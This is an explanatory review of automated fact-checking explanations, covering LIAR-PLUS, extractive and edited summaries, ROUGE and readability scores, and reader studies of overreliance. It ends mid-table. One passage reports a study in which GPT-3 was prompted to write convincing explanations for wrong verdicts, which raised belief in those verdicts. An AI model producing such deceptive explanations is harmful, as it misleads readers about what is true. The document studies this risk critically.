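# Short explanations in automated fact-checking: do they help readers judge claims?

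## What a fact-check explanation is and how it is meant to help

Fact-checking is the work of finding out whether a public statement is true. Newspapers do it, and so do specialist organisations such as PolitiFact, an American site whose journalists rate politicians' statements. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) notes that checking a single statement can take a professional several hours or days. False statements spread faster than that, so computer scientists have built automated fact-checking systems, programs that take in a statement and output a label such as "true" or "false". Many of these programs now add a few sentences of reasons, in the hope that these will help readers resist misinformation better than a label alone would.

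### One claim and its fact-check

In automated fact-checking, the statement being checked is called the claim. For example, on 7 June 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Eric Johnson, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, defended offshore drilling on his blog. He wrote that America's last major oil spill from a drilling accident had happened over 40 years earlier, in 1969.

Ten days later, PolitiFact published its check, *Johnson says last major drilling spill was in 1969* (Mariano, 2010). The body of such an article, which gives the evidence and reasoning, is called the ruling comments. Johnson's campaign had offered a newspaper column as proof, but Mariano used a 71-page report by the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, which listed 17 blowouts at American marine wells since 1964. The 1969 spill off Santa Barbara, California, was the largest of these, at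 about 100,000 barrels, and ranked seventh in the world. But two American blowouts in 1970 ranked eighth and tenth, and six more after 1990 released nearly 13,700 barrels in total. Whether any of these counted as "major" was harder to decide, so Mariano asked three scientists, who said that the volume of a spill has little to do with the damage. One cited a ship that ran aground in Massachusetts and spilled roughly 4,500 barrels of oil, which was still harming wildlife there four decades later.

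The article ends with the justification, a few sentences that sum all this up, and the verdict. Santa Barbara was the nation's largest well blowout but not its last major spill, two of the world's largest followed in American waters within a year or so, and far smaller spills have been devastating. The verdict is one of six labels that run from True through Mostly True, Half True, Barely True and False to "Pants on Fire". Mariano's verdict was False.

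*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), the first study of how a machine might write such justifications, later used this case as its example, but with the verdict "Half-True". However, PolitiFact rated the claim False, including in Holan's (2010) *Fact-checking the oil spill*, a round-up from the same week. A week later, in *Candidate: Oil spills from tankers more common* (2010), Mariano rated another sentence from the same blog post Half True. Perhaps someone confused the two ratings, but this is a guess.

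Atanasova and colleagues took the example from LIAR-PLUS, a dataset of 12,836 PolitiFact claims with their verdicts and justifications. The justifications were extracted from the ends of the articles, and any sentence that named the verdict was removed. The remaining ruling comments average 904 words (39 sentences), and the justifications average 89 words (four sentences).

That tenfold difference is the practical reason for this line of research. Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2021), in *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing*, call ruling comments hard to read and too long to serve readers as explanations. They describe how earlier researchers had proposed having a program select a few sentences from the ruling comments to use as "short layman explanations". A short explanation, in this sense, is a machine-made text of a few sentences from which a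 lay reader can learn why a claim got its verdict.

Jolly and colleagues offer no evidence from readers that 904 words is too many, though it is easy to believe. Readers of Mariano's article already have a short justification, because Mariano wrote one, so a machine-made version is useful only where no journalist has summed up the reasons. The human justifications in LIAR-PLUS serve as model answers for training and scoring programs meant to work in those other cases. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) recounts how some researchers have moved on to programs that draft whole fact-checking articles, which again give readers a long text.

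### The steps of automated fact-checking

Guo and colleagues divide automated fact-checking into steps that mirror a journalist's. A system first finds a claim worth checking, such as a figure for COVID-19 cases rather than a truism like "water is wet". It then retrieves evidence, reaches a verdict, and explains the verdict. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what professional fact-checkers need, lists the same four tasks. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (2024) describes some systems that write the explanation after the verdict and take the verdict as input, so that the two agree. Others write the reasons first and derive the verdict from them, produce both with one model, or keep the two processes separate. When a system writes reasons to match a verdict, readers can get matching reasons for a wrong verdict, and when it keeps the processes separate,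 they may get reasons that contradict the verdict.

### How an explanation should counter misinformation

Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, examined 100 highly cited automated fact-checking papers and found that 82 presented their work as a way to limit misinformation. Most were vague about how. Where the intended use involved producing justifications, only about 6% of the accounts mentioned who would use them, and the users were always journalists. The papers hardly mention ordinary readers, so we have to piece together the reasoning for how explanations would help them. That reasoning seems to need six links, each requiring its own kind of study.

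1. A system can produce explanations quickly and in quantity. To test this, researchers can run it on fresh claims, time it, and compare every sentence with the evidence. Speed is worth little without fidelity, which means that the explanation asserts only what its evidence supports.
2. People read the explanation. Usage logs from a live platform can settle this. A laboratory cannot, since researchers there pay participants to read.
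3. Readers understand it. Researchers can ask comprehension questions, or hide the verdict and ask people to infer it from the explanation, as Atanasova and colleagues did with a small panel of annotators.
4. Readers can check the verdict against the reasons. The test is to plant wrong verdicts among right ones and count how many readers notice.
5. Readers correct their beliefs. This takes a randomised experiment in which some people see the explanation and others see a bare verdict or nothing, and all of them rate true claims as well as false ones, preferably again some weeks later.
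6. Readers share fewer falsehoods. Surveys can ask what people intend to share; a field experiment on a platform can count what they do share.

The first link is weaker than it looks for systems that shorten ruling comments, because someone must already have written those comments. Badertscher (2015), in *Fact-checkers look at Georgia tuition, Trump and state water usage*, reports that researching one claim at PolitiFact's Georgia desk takes from hours to a few days or longer. A program that condenses the result in a second does not shorten that wait. Only a system that gathers its own evidence removes it, and the reader then depends on the program for the verdict as well as the wording.

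The losses at each step also multiply. Suppose (the figures are invented) that half of the people who believe a false claim read the explanation beside it, four in five of those readers understand it, and half of those who understand it change their minds. One in five of the original believers then drops the belief. In an experiment that paid everyone to read the explanation, two in five would drop it, which is accurate for the participants but twice the effect outside the experiment.

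The oil spill example suggests how a reader might check a verdict against the reasons given for it. Mariano's justification describes the claim as "not factually correct" and concludes that singling out 1969 "makes no sense". A careful reader who saw those words beside the label "Half-True" would have grounds to doubt the label, which the label alone would not provide. But this depends on the reasons being sound and the reader being able to weigh them. Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe several ways in which even credible evidence can mislead. A system that presents one source as the relevant one may lead readers to accept a choice they would not have made themselves. Several documents can look like independent confirmation when they all go back to a single origin. Prejudiced readers may also draw a wrong inference from a true fact.

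Guo and colleagues give a different reason for wanting explanations, which is that merely calling something false often fails to persuade. That is a fair point about human fact-checks, where the verdict has usually held up through days of work. When the verdict comes from a machine, persuasion helps readers correct their beliefs if the verdict is right but misleads them if it is wrong, and readers can tell which has happened only by checking for themselves.

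### Four meanings of "useful"

Researchers who call an explanation useful may mean different things. They may mean that readers rate it clear, convincing or helpful, that readers can tell the verdict from it, that readers judge claims more accurately with it than without it, or that readers go on to believe and share fewer falsehoods. Most researchers in the field give the last of these as their purpose. An explanation can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another.

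The clearest case is a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, deliberately generated such explanations. They gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", whichever was wrong. The prompts included a dozen explanations from LIAR-PLUS, a fact-checking dataset, as examples of style. In one false headline, the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The model's defence of it described a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh. The verdict is clear from the text, and the detail makes it sound researched.

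Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the system's feedback, and could then revise their rating. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the explanation increased the wrong label's effect by more than 40%. Danry and colleagues picked the best of several candidate texts, so the effect may be larger than an ordinary system's unintended errors would produce. But GPT-3's writing was weak by present standards, which may have made the effect smaller.

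Readers' approval of an explanation can be a subtly misleading sign of how much it helps them. In a reader study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants found explanations especially useful when the model's answer was correct, but also when the model was highly certain. The first result is reassuring, but the second is less so because a model can be certain and wrong. Judging claims accurately also doesn't guarantee that readers will share fewer false ones. Someone who marks a claim false while reading the explanation may forget the reasons a month later, or may share the claim because it is funny.

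### Discernment and overreliance

A reader can come to believe fewer falsehoods by believing less of everything. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, therefore recommend measuring discernment rather than belief in false claims alone. Discernment is usually the average rating of true content minus the average rating of false content. Suppose a reader sees ten true claims and ten false ones, first without explanations and then with one of two different sets of explanations.

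| | True claims believed | False claims believed | Discernment (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Explanations A | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Explanations B | 7 | 2 | 5 |

In a study that showed only false claims, A and B would look equally successful, since each halves the number of falsehoods believed. But A doesn't make the reader any better at telling true from false. It may even leave her worse off, because true content is far more common than false content on social media. In a feed of 90 true items and 10 false ones, the same fall of two in ten would mean she believed 18 fewer true items and 2 fewer false ones. Guay and colleagues add that plain subtraction gives equal weight to believing a truth and rejecting a falsehood, and that researchers who value these differently should say so in advance and change the weights.

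The row for A could have more than one cause. The explanations may have made the reader suspicious of everything. Or the system may have got 18 of the 20 verdicts right but declared two true claims false, with good-sounding reasons, and she followed it. She could then end up no more discerning than before, even though the system was right 90% of the time. Following those two wrong verdicts would be overreliance, which *Show me the evidence* (Warren et al., 2026) defines as accepting or following incorrect AI recommendations.

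Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using explanations from GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT. Readers judged 87% of claims correctly when the explanation reached the right verdict, compared with 61% for people who judged the same claims unaided. When the explanation reached the wrong verdict, they judged 35% correctly, compared with 49% unaided. Explanations thus raised accuracy by 26 points on claims the model got right and lowered it by 14 points on those it got wrong, though these figures are rough because each condition had only 16 readers. If these effects stayed the same whatever the model's accuracy, explanations would raise readers' average accuracy as long as the model was right more than about 35% of the time (14 divided by 40), which is less often than random guessing would be. Average accuracy can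 therefore improve even when readers rely far too much on the explanations, and a study has to report results for wrong verdicts separately to reveal that overreliance.

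## Extracting a short explanation from a long fact-check

In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues treated explanation as summarisation. Their program took a claim and its ruling comments and copied out the four sentences that looked most like a journalist's justification. The result is an extractive summary, in which every sentence is copied word for word from the source, whereas an abstractive summary puts the content into new words.

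Atanasova (2022), in *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, gives two arguments for copying sentences from the fact-check instead of writing new ones. First, an extract contains only information that is correct given its source, which nobody can guarantee for newly generated text. Second, a program needs fewer examples to learn to select sentences than to write them, which mattered because the LIAR-PLUS dataset is small.

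Tariq Alhindi and colleagues created LIAR-PLUS in 2018 to help programs predict verdicts, not explain them. They added justifications to LIAR, a 2017 dataset that left out evidence altogether, according to the survey *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023). They deleted any sentence that named the verdict, since a program could otherwise have found the answer in the text. Atanasova and colleagues then reused these justifications as model answers for explanations, so their program learned from texts that often lacked the journalist's concluding sentence.

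Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, found that some justifications in LIAR-PLUS are just the last five sentences of the article. They judged these too poor to use and dropped them from their own version of the dataset, which has 6,451 claims. Atanasova and colleagues used nearly all of the dataset, with 10,146 claims for training, 1,278 for tuning and 1,255 for testing. Their scores therefore include some cases where the reference justification was poor.

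### Measuring likeness with ROUGE

To pick sentences that resemble a justification, a program has to score the resemblance, usually with ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which counts the words or word sequences that two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

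Each version gives three scores. Precision is the share of the machine's words that appear in the human text, and recall is the share of the human's words that appear in the machine's text. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a text can't get a high F1 just by being very long or very short.

Jolly and colleagues reproduce a COVID-19 fact-check containing the sentence "Death rates alone do not define an epidemic". If this is the human text and a machine writes "Death rates alone define an epidemic", the machine's sentence reverses the meaning but still gets very high ROUGE scores. For ROUGE-1, all six of the machine's words occur in the human sentence, so precision is 1. Six of the eight human words occur in the machine's sentence, so recall is 0.75, and F1 is 0.86. For ROUGE-2, four of the machine's five word pairs match four of the human's seven, which gives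 an F1 of 0.67.

A faithful rewording does worse. The journalist summarized the same point as "Death rates alone don't determine whether an outbreak is an epidemic".

| Compared with "Death rates alone do not define an epidemic" | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Death rates alone define an epidemic" | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| "Death rates alone don't determine whether an outbreak is an epidemic" | 0.53 | 0.35 |

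Over a thousand long texts such accidents partly average out, and an extract cannot drop a "not" from the middle of a sentence. But averaging doesn't remove ROUGE's bias towards text that repeats the claim. PolitiFact's justifications usually begin by restating the claim. Russo and colleagues found that about 71% of a claim's words recur in the justification, falling to 39% once they removed its first sentence. They point out that a program that only wrote "It is not true that", followed by the claim, would therefore get a high ROUGE score without explaining anything. Training a program on ROUGE likewise rewards it for repeating the claim.

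### Training a program to pick sentences

Journalists write their justifications from scratch, so the training data did not include labels for which sentences to copy. Atanasova and colleagues had to create these labels themselves. For each training claim, they searched the ruling comments for the four sentences with the highest ROUGE-2 F1 against the human justification, because justifications average four sentences. Their search was greedy, taking the best available option at each step instead of comparing every combination, of which an article of average length (39 sentences) has 82,251. They called the chosen sentences the oracle. A working system could not find the oracle for a new article, since the search requires the justification that the system is supposed to supply.

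Atanasova and colleagues then trained a program to predict which sentences were in the oracle without seeing the justification. They built it on DistilBERT, a compact language model that represents each word in its context as a list of numbers. They put a marker in front of every sentence in the ruling comments, and a small extra network converted the numbers for each marker into a probability that the sentence belonged to the oracle. Training adjusted the network to give oracle sentences high probabilities and other sentences low ones. Given a new article, the program outputs the four sentences with the highest probabilities.

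DistilBERT accepts only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and most of these articles are longer. The program therefore processed each article in windows of 300 tokens, each overlapping the next by 60, and averaged the numbers in the overlaps. It stopped at 1,200 tokens. The PolitiFact articles in Russo and colleagues' dataset average about 1,130, so the program probably did not process the final paragraphs of many articles.

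A second program used the same language model and ruling comments to predict the verdict. Unlike the first, it had one marker in front of the claim and produced a probability for each of PolitiFact's six labels.

Atanasova and colleagues then combined the two tasks in a joint model. Between DistilBERT and the two outputs they placed a layer that holds some features for each task alone and some for both, and that learns how to mix them. What the network learns about verdicts can thus affect which sentences it picks, and the other way round. Training minimised a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks:

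total loss = 0.9 × explanation loss + 0.1 × verdict loss

These unequal weights mainly correct for a difference in scale between the two losses. A network that assigns every sentence a 4-in-39 chance of belonging to the oracle has an average loss of about 0.33 per sentence, while one that assigns equal probability to each of six verdicts has a loss of about 1.79. After weighting, these losses become 0.30 and 0.18.

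The program can base its verdict on anything in the article, whether or not it appears in the four sentences the reader sees. It selects those sentences to imitate a journalist's summary. The extract is therefore a guess at why PolitiFact reached its verdict, and the program may have reached its own verdict for other reasons. Augenstein (2021), in *Towards Explainable Fact Checking*, writes that an explanation would ideally come directly from the model's internal layers, but calls this extremely challenging.

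### How close the extracts came

Atanasova and colleagues scored the extracts against the human justifications for the test claims. They also scored the oracle and a baseline that copies the first four sentences of every article. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100.

| Explanation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four sentences | 28.1 | 7.0 | 24.4 |
| Separate model (explanation only) | 35.7 | 13.5 | 31.6 |
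| Joint model (explanation and verdict) | 35.1 | 12.9 | 30.9 |
| Oracle | 43.6 | 22.2 | 39.3 |

On ROUGE-1, the separate model scored about halfway between the first four sentences and the oracle, so it did learn something about what a justification looks like. Joint training slightly lowered the scores. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the joint model shifted towards sentences that matter for the verdict, which are not always those worded most like the justification. Their annotators ranked the joint model's extracts somewhat higher overall. The difference in ROUGE may also be partly chance, since the two models differ by only 0.6 points and Jolly and colleagues later computed a 95% confidence interval about 1.2 points wide for similar extracts.

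Another experiment by Jolly and colleagues gives better evidence for the mismatch. They trained a model only to predict verdicts, then selected the six sentences that most influenced its predictions. These scored 29.6 on ROUGE-1, hardly more than the first six sentences of the article (29.2) and well below six sentences from a model trained on the oracle (34.4). They acknowledge that measures of influence are noisy, so this result may understate how much the two kinds of sentence overlap.

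The oracle's ROUGE-1 score of 43.6 is roughly the highest a four-sentence extract can achieve, though the greedy search may have missed a better combination and it maximised ROUGE-2 rather than ROUGE-1. Augenstein's figures show why the score is so far below 100. The full ruling comments contain about 79% of the words in the justification but only 34% of its word pairs, so a program that only copies cannot reproduce most of the journalist's phrasing, even if it copies the entire article.

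A limit on how much wording extracted sentences can share with the human justification doesn't necessarily limit their usefulness, since they can give the same reason in other words. Atanasova and colleagues present one oracle as close to average. It concerns a claim, rated False by PolitiFact, that the bus system in Milwaukee County has "among the highest fares in the nation". The oracle sentences report that nine cities on a list charged more than Milwaukee's $2.25 cash fare, that the highest fare was $4, and that passengers with a Smart Card paid $1.75. Atanasova and colleagues consider this a sufficient explanation, and it does contain the main facts. But it doesn't give the length of the list, and tenth place on a long list could well be among the highest. Even the best available sentences left out the comparison that decided the verdict, which the human justification supplies by adding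 that regular passengers' fares are about average.

### What the verdict scores add

If an extract contains the reasons for a verdict, a program should be able to predict the verdict from it. Atanasova and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict verdicts from different texts and measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each of the six labels, which counts rare labels as much as common ones. Random guessing would score about 0.17.

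| What the verdict model read with the claim | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Oracle sentences | 0.300 |
| Full ruling comments | 0.313 |
| Full ruling comments, joint model | 0.323 |
| Human justification | 0.443 |

An earlier model that used only facts about the claim, such as who made it, scored 0.274. DistilBERT scored just 0.04 higher with some 900 words of professional reasoning as input, which suggests that it used very little of the reasoning. The differences among the first three rows are even smaller. With 1,255 test claims, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.01, so it is hard to be confident that joint training improved the verdicts, or that the oracle sentences lost information in the full comments.

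The gap between 0.323 and 0.443 is too large to dismiss in this way. One explanation is that journalists add inferences that no single sentence of the article contains, as in the bus example. Another is that DistilBERT handles a short text more easily than a long one, which it has to process in overlapping windows.

The oracle's four sentences are roughly as short as a justification, yet they produced the lowest score in the table, so shortness alone evidently does not help much. This is only a partial test, because the oracle sentences were chosen for sharing the most word pairs with the justification, which may be a poor way to find the sentences that decide the verdict. Four sentences chosen because they decide the verdict might do better. Comparing them with a human justification of the same length would be more informative.

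The wording of the justifications probably matters too. Deleting the sentences that name the verdict leaves many phrases that hint at it, such as "not factually correct" in the justification for the oil spill claim. In another justification, the journalist accuses a politician of "cherry-picking". A classifier can learn that this word tends to go with the middling verdicts without following the argument. Such hints are hard to separate from inferences, since "cherry-picking" is itself a conclusion the journalist drew from several figures. On balance, the scores favour the view that humans add something over the view that short input is easier, but they don't show how much of the addition is reasoning.

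A later result is consistent with this. *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025) trained classifiers on arguments that Llama, a large language model, wrote for and against each claim. Without these arguments, macro F1 fell by 56% on one dataset and 48% on another. This does not settle the question, because removing the arguments left the classifier with only the claim, so it lost the evidence as well as the reasoning.

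### What a reader loses in an extract

The outputs show what goes wrong more clearly than the average scores do. In one test claim, a congressional candidate named Sebring said that Representative Gwen Moore was Wisconsin's most absent member of Congress and had missed nearly 17% of House votes in the second quarter of 2012. PolitiFact rated this Mostly True. The human justification was that the figure is right but cherry-picked from Moore's worst quarter, and that Moore also had the delegation's worst record over a longer period.

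The separate model's extract begins "Then he turns to the ad's main point" and repeats the claim. The next sentence starts "That, again, compares to the median of 2.5 percent", and the one after gives the state delegation's average. The extract ends with the question of whether Moore really is the most absent member. A reader cannot tell who "he" is or what "that" refers to, and never gets an answer to the question. The neighbouring sentences in the original article supplied both the context and the answer.

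Journalists wrote the extracted sentences, so each one is as easy to read as a sentence in the human justifications, but they were not written to stand next to each other. Readability formulas do not detect this problem. Jolly and colleagues measured a Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends on the length of words and sentences, of 58.6 for extracts of this kind and 58.8 for the human justifications.

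The joint model did better on the same claim. According to its extract, Moore topped the delegation in the quarter Sebring cited, missed an average of 3.4% of votes in five other quarters, and missed 6.98% over the full session. A careful reader could infer from these figures that Sebring had picked an unusually bad quarter, but the extract omits that conclusion. It also omits Moore's rank for the full session, which made the claim mostly true despite the cherry-picking.

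Extracts also repeat themselves. Marco Rubio, then running for the Senate, had claimed that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted, and PolitiFact rated this Half True. The separate model's extract states the claim twice, adds that there were 500,000 permanent modifications, and ends with a quotation fragment, "The temporary modifications." It gives no reason for any verdict. The problem is partly in the model answer, which consists of a question about how Rubio fared and a restatement of the claim, perhaps because the sentences that gave the reasons also named the verdict and had been deleted. The separate model's extract resembled that text more closely than the joint model's did, so it received the higher ROUGE score, although the joint model found the most relevant fact, that 699,924 trial modifications had been cancelled. But that is slightly more than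 half of the 1.3 million, so a reader might reasonably conclude that the claim was true.

Missing synthesis does the most damage when the individual facts seem to support a false claim. Russo and colleagues give the example of a claim, checked by the British organisation Full Fact, that Covid-19 vaccinations had caused 1,400 deaths and a million injuries in the UK. In its one-sentence summary, Full Fact explained that people had reported these deaths and possible side effects after vaccination, but that the vaccine had not necessarily caused them. Russo and colleagues' extractor instead chose the two sentences of the article most similar to the claim. The first describes a newspaper front page that made the claim. The second gives the medicines regulator's figure of just over 1,470 deaths "following" a vaccination. To a reader who overlooks the word "following", this looks like official confirmation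 of the claim, with a slightly higher number of deaths.

This mistake was probably not just bad luck, because a sentence that closely resembles a false claim often reports the claim, while the one that refutes it may use quite different words. A method prone to this mistake can still get the best ROUGE score. Of the three untrained methods that Russo and colleagues compared, choosing sentences by their similarity to the claim did best. It scored 0.393 on ROUGE-1 for PolitiFact articles, against 0.373 for choosing the sentences most central to the article and 0.347 for cutting the article short.

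An extract can state a rumour as fact. Jolly and colleagues applied the joint approach to PUBHEALTH, a dataset of public health claims with journalists' explanations, taking five sentences from each article. One false claim was that the media had covered up an incident in San Bernardino in which Muslim men shot at hikers. In the extract's first two sentences, heavily armed Muslims "open fire" on campers and hikers in a park, and a group of such men "was arrested outside Los Angeles" for it. Readers learn only in the third sentence that there was no evidence of a crime and that the men were released. Later sentences add that the police had described them only as "males" and that the rumour came from an unreliable website.

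The original article presumably quoted the rumour to debunk it. Copying sentences out of it removed whatever signalled this, so the first two sentences read like a news report. Anyone who stops there, as hurried readers do, sees only the rumour. Those who read on must work out for themselves that the rest contradicts the beginning.

The case also complicates the argument that extracts are always factual with respect to their source. The extract copies every sentence exactly but still fails on fidelity, because the article did not assert the first two sentences and its evidence does not support them. The extract did have one advantage over the human explanation in the dataset. It includes what the police found, while the human explanation only lists other false stories that one of the websites had published.

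### The need for a finished fact-check

A better extractor might avoid some of these faults, for instance by skipping quoted rumours or by including the previous sentence when an extracted one contains "he" or "that". But it would still need a journalist's finished article to extract from. Augenstein calls this "a simplified setting", and Russo and colleagues list the same assumption as a limitation of their datasets.

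The assumption covers much more than the search for documents, because ruling comments also contain the comparisons, the expert opinions and often the conclusion. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) used a classifier to sort evidence by whether it came from a credible source, an unreliable source or an existing fact-check. The classifier recognised 98.5% of the justifications in LIAR-PLUS as fact-check text. It also recognised 83.6% of a dataset of passages highlighted in PolitiFact and Snopes articles, so the body of a fact-check is usually recognisable too. A program that reads this material is given much of the answer, so its scores don't show how well it would do without that help.

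Extraction could still be useful when an old falsehood returns and someone has already checked it, but a new claim has no fact-check to condense. Atanasova and colleagues hoped that trained models could later handle claims without human explanations, and named generating explanations from web pages as the obvious next step. But in the oil spill case, a program that could copy only from the industry report would have missed the scientists' views on damage, because Mariano got those by interviewing them.

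## Rewriting extracts and generating explanations from evidence

To produce a coherent explanation, a program can edit a disjointed extract or write a new text. Either way, the wording is no longer a journalist's, so somebody has to check each new sentence against the evidence.

### Editing by trial and error

Jolly and colleagues edited extracts of six sentences for LIAR-PLUS and five for PUBHEALTH. They had no pairs of rough and polished explanations to learn from, so their program makes random changes and keeps those that score well. At each of 220 steps, it picks a phrase at random and tries one of three operations:

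- Insertion: the program puts a blank before the phrase, and RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, supplies a word.
- Deletion: the program removes the phrase.
- Reordering: the program tries several new positions for the phrase and keeps the version that GPT-2, an early text-generating model, rates as most probable.

It then scores the new version:

score = fluency^1.5 × meaning × length^1.4 × entities^0.95

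Fluency is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. Meaning combines two measures of similarity to the original extract, one for the least well preserved keyword and one for the whole text. The length term rises as the text gets shorter, but the program rejects anything under 40 tokens. Entities is the number of names, such as those of people, places and organisations. The terms are multiplied, so a text with a very low value for one of them gets a low overall score.

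As written, the fluency term rewards almost any deletion, because each deleted word removes a factor smaller than 1 from the product. If a typical word had a probability of 1 in 20, cutting three words would multiply fluency by 8,000, which would far outweigh any loss of meaning. But editing shortened the texts by only 13% on LIAR-PLUS and 17% on PUBHEALTH, so the program probably corrected for length in a way that Jolly and colleagues do not describe.

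The program accepts an insertion only if it raises the score by more than 10%. A deletion may lower the score by less than 3%, and a reordering by less than 6%. Accepting these small losses lets the program pass through a slightly worse version on the way to a better one.

After the last search step, a grammar checker corrects capitals and punctuation, and the program drops any sentence without a verb. Pegasus, a summarisation model, then paraphrases the result. The scoring function never checks this paraphrase because it is written after the search.

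### Readability scores

Jolly and colleagues describe texts with a Flesch Reading Ease score of 60 to 70 as plain English that 13- to 15-year-olds can easily understand, and texts scoring 30 to 50 as difficult and suited to college students.

| | LIAR-PLUS: Flesch | ROUGE-1 | Tokens | PUBHEALTH: Flesch | ROUGE-1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | 58.8 | 34.4 | 136 | 48.6 | 29.9 | 142 |
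| After editing | 60.2 | 33.9 | 119 | 53.8 | 29.4 | 117 |
| After paraphrasing | 66.3 | 33.9 | 99 | 61.4 | 28.4 | 95 |
| Human explanation | 58.8 | – | 89 | 49.3 | – | 86 |

By this measure, the final texts are easier to read than the journalists' own. Most of the gain came from paraphrasing, but Flesch scores were up to 4.3 points lower when the extracts were not edited first.

The formula shows how little such a gain can mean:

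Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

An explanation of 89 words, the average length of a LIAR-PLUS justification, scores about 49 for Flesch reading ease if it has four sentences and averages 1.6 syllables per word. Splitting the same words into eight sentences raises the score to about 60, from college level to the edge of plain English, without making any idea simpler. Shorter sentences may also account for much of the LIAR-PLUS gain. If all six sentences remained, their average length fell from about 23 tokens to 16, which would add roughly 6 of the 7.5 points.

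The formula also ignores meaning altogether. Replacing "rose" with "fell" leaves the score unchanged, and so does shuffling the words within a sentence.

### Edits that damage the meaning

One false PUBHEALTH claim was that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) might have to stop calling COVID-19 an "epidemic" because the death rate was so low. The extract reported that deaths had fallen since the previous week but remained at the epidemic threshold and were likely to increase.

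Editing removed both of these qualifications and left a sentence that ended "said deaths decreased, but". Pegasus completed it with "but that's what the latest CDC statement says". The resulting text omitted the facts that counted against the claim and kept only the one that supports it.

The rewriting also introduced errors into the other sentences. The extract quoted the CDC's definition of an epidemic as an increase in cases "above what is normally expected" in a population. The final version describes an increase in cases "of a disease attributed to COVID-19" and credits the definition to "the CDC's page on Facebook", but the extract mentioned only a Facebook post that shared the claim. The final version also drops the word "alone" from the statement that death rates "alone" do not define an epidemic. This suggests that death rates are irrelevant, although the CDC's statement had compared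 deaths with a threshold.

Jolly and colleagues write that the edited explanations for this claim and for the San Bernardino rumour preserve the information needed for the fact-check, which is doubtful in both cases. The San Bernardino extract said there was no evidence that any of the detained men had committed a crime. The final version says there is no evidence of a crime by "any of the campers or hikers", who were the supposed victims. An edit had moved the campers and hikers into that sentence, which Pegasus then made grammatical.

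We can't tell from two examples how common such errors are, but the scoring function was poorly suited to preventing them. The keywords were still there, and moving a phrase changes the similarity between whole texts very little. The score also does not compare the text with the claim or the verdict. Paraphrasing then made the errors harder to notice, because a sentence ending in "but" would at least have shown readers that something was missing.

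Newer systems can check for this directly. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) adapts explanations to individual readers and uses a language model to compare each rewritten version with the evidence, looking for changes to the verdict's meaning, scope or uncertainty.

### New wording for health claims

In *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, Kotonya and Toni (2020) had already gone further than editing. They reasoned that an explanation should be free to use simpler words than its source because lay readers struggle with medical terms. To train a program to write such explanations, they built PUBHEALTH, a dataset of 11,832 claims from fact-checking sites, news agencies and a site that reviews health journalism.

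Many of the model answers in PUBHEALTH are not really explanations. Kotonya and Toni assumed that health headlines from the Associated Press and Reuters were true, and these headlines make up 4,103 of the 6,176 true claims. One such claim is "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths". Its "explanation" is a summary of the news story, which says that a man who had lost his wife and son urged lawmakers to act. The summary repeats the claim in more detail but gives no reason to believe it.

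The program ranks an article's sentences by their similarity to the claim, then passes them and the claim to a model already trained to summarise news. Kotonya and Toni trained a general version on fact-checks and news about subjects other than health, and a health version on PUBHEALTH. The health version had the higher ROUGE-1 score, 32.3 against 31.4.

Their own example shows that this difference guarantees little about any single explanation. The claim was that under Obamacare, Medicare covers hospital admission for patients aged 76 and older only if their primary care physician admits them. The general version generated a correct explanation, that nothing in the law requires this. The health version's explanation started with a denial of a different requirement, about admission "after paying the Part B deductible", followed by "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage."

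### Three tests of coherence

Kotonya and Toni recognised that ROUGE does not fully measure the quality of an explanation, so they defined three properties an explanation can have. The definitions use entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true.

- Strong global coherence: every sentence in the explanation entails the claim.
- Weak global coherence: no sentence in the explanation contradicts the claim.
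- Local coherence: no two sentences in the explanation contradict each other.

A good explanation of a false claim should contradict it, so Kotonya and Toni counted such contradictions as neutral. This lets the explanation satisfy weak global coherence, but it can never satisfy strong global coherence. Yet an explanation that simply repeats a claim, true or false, without giving any reasons has all three properties.

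Five annotators judged explanations of 25 claims. Kotonya and Toni also evaluated the whole test set with models trained to recognise entailment. The table gives the percentage of explanations with each property, based on one of these models, a version of RoBERTa.

| Explanation | Judged by | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
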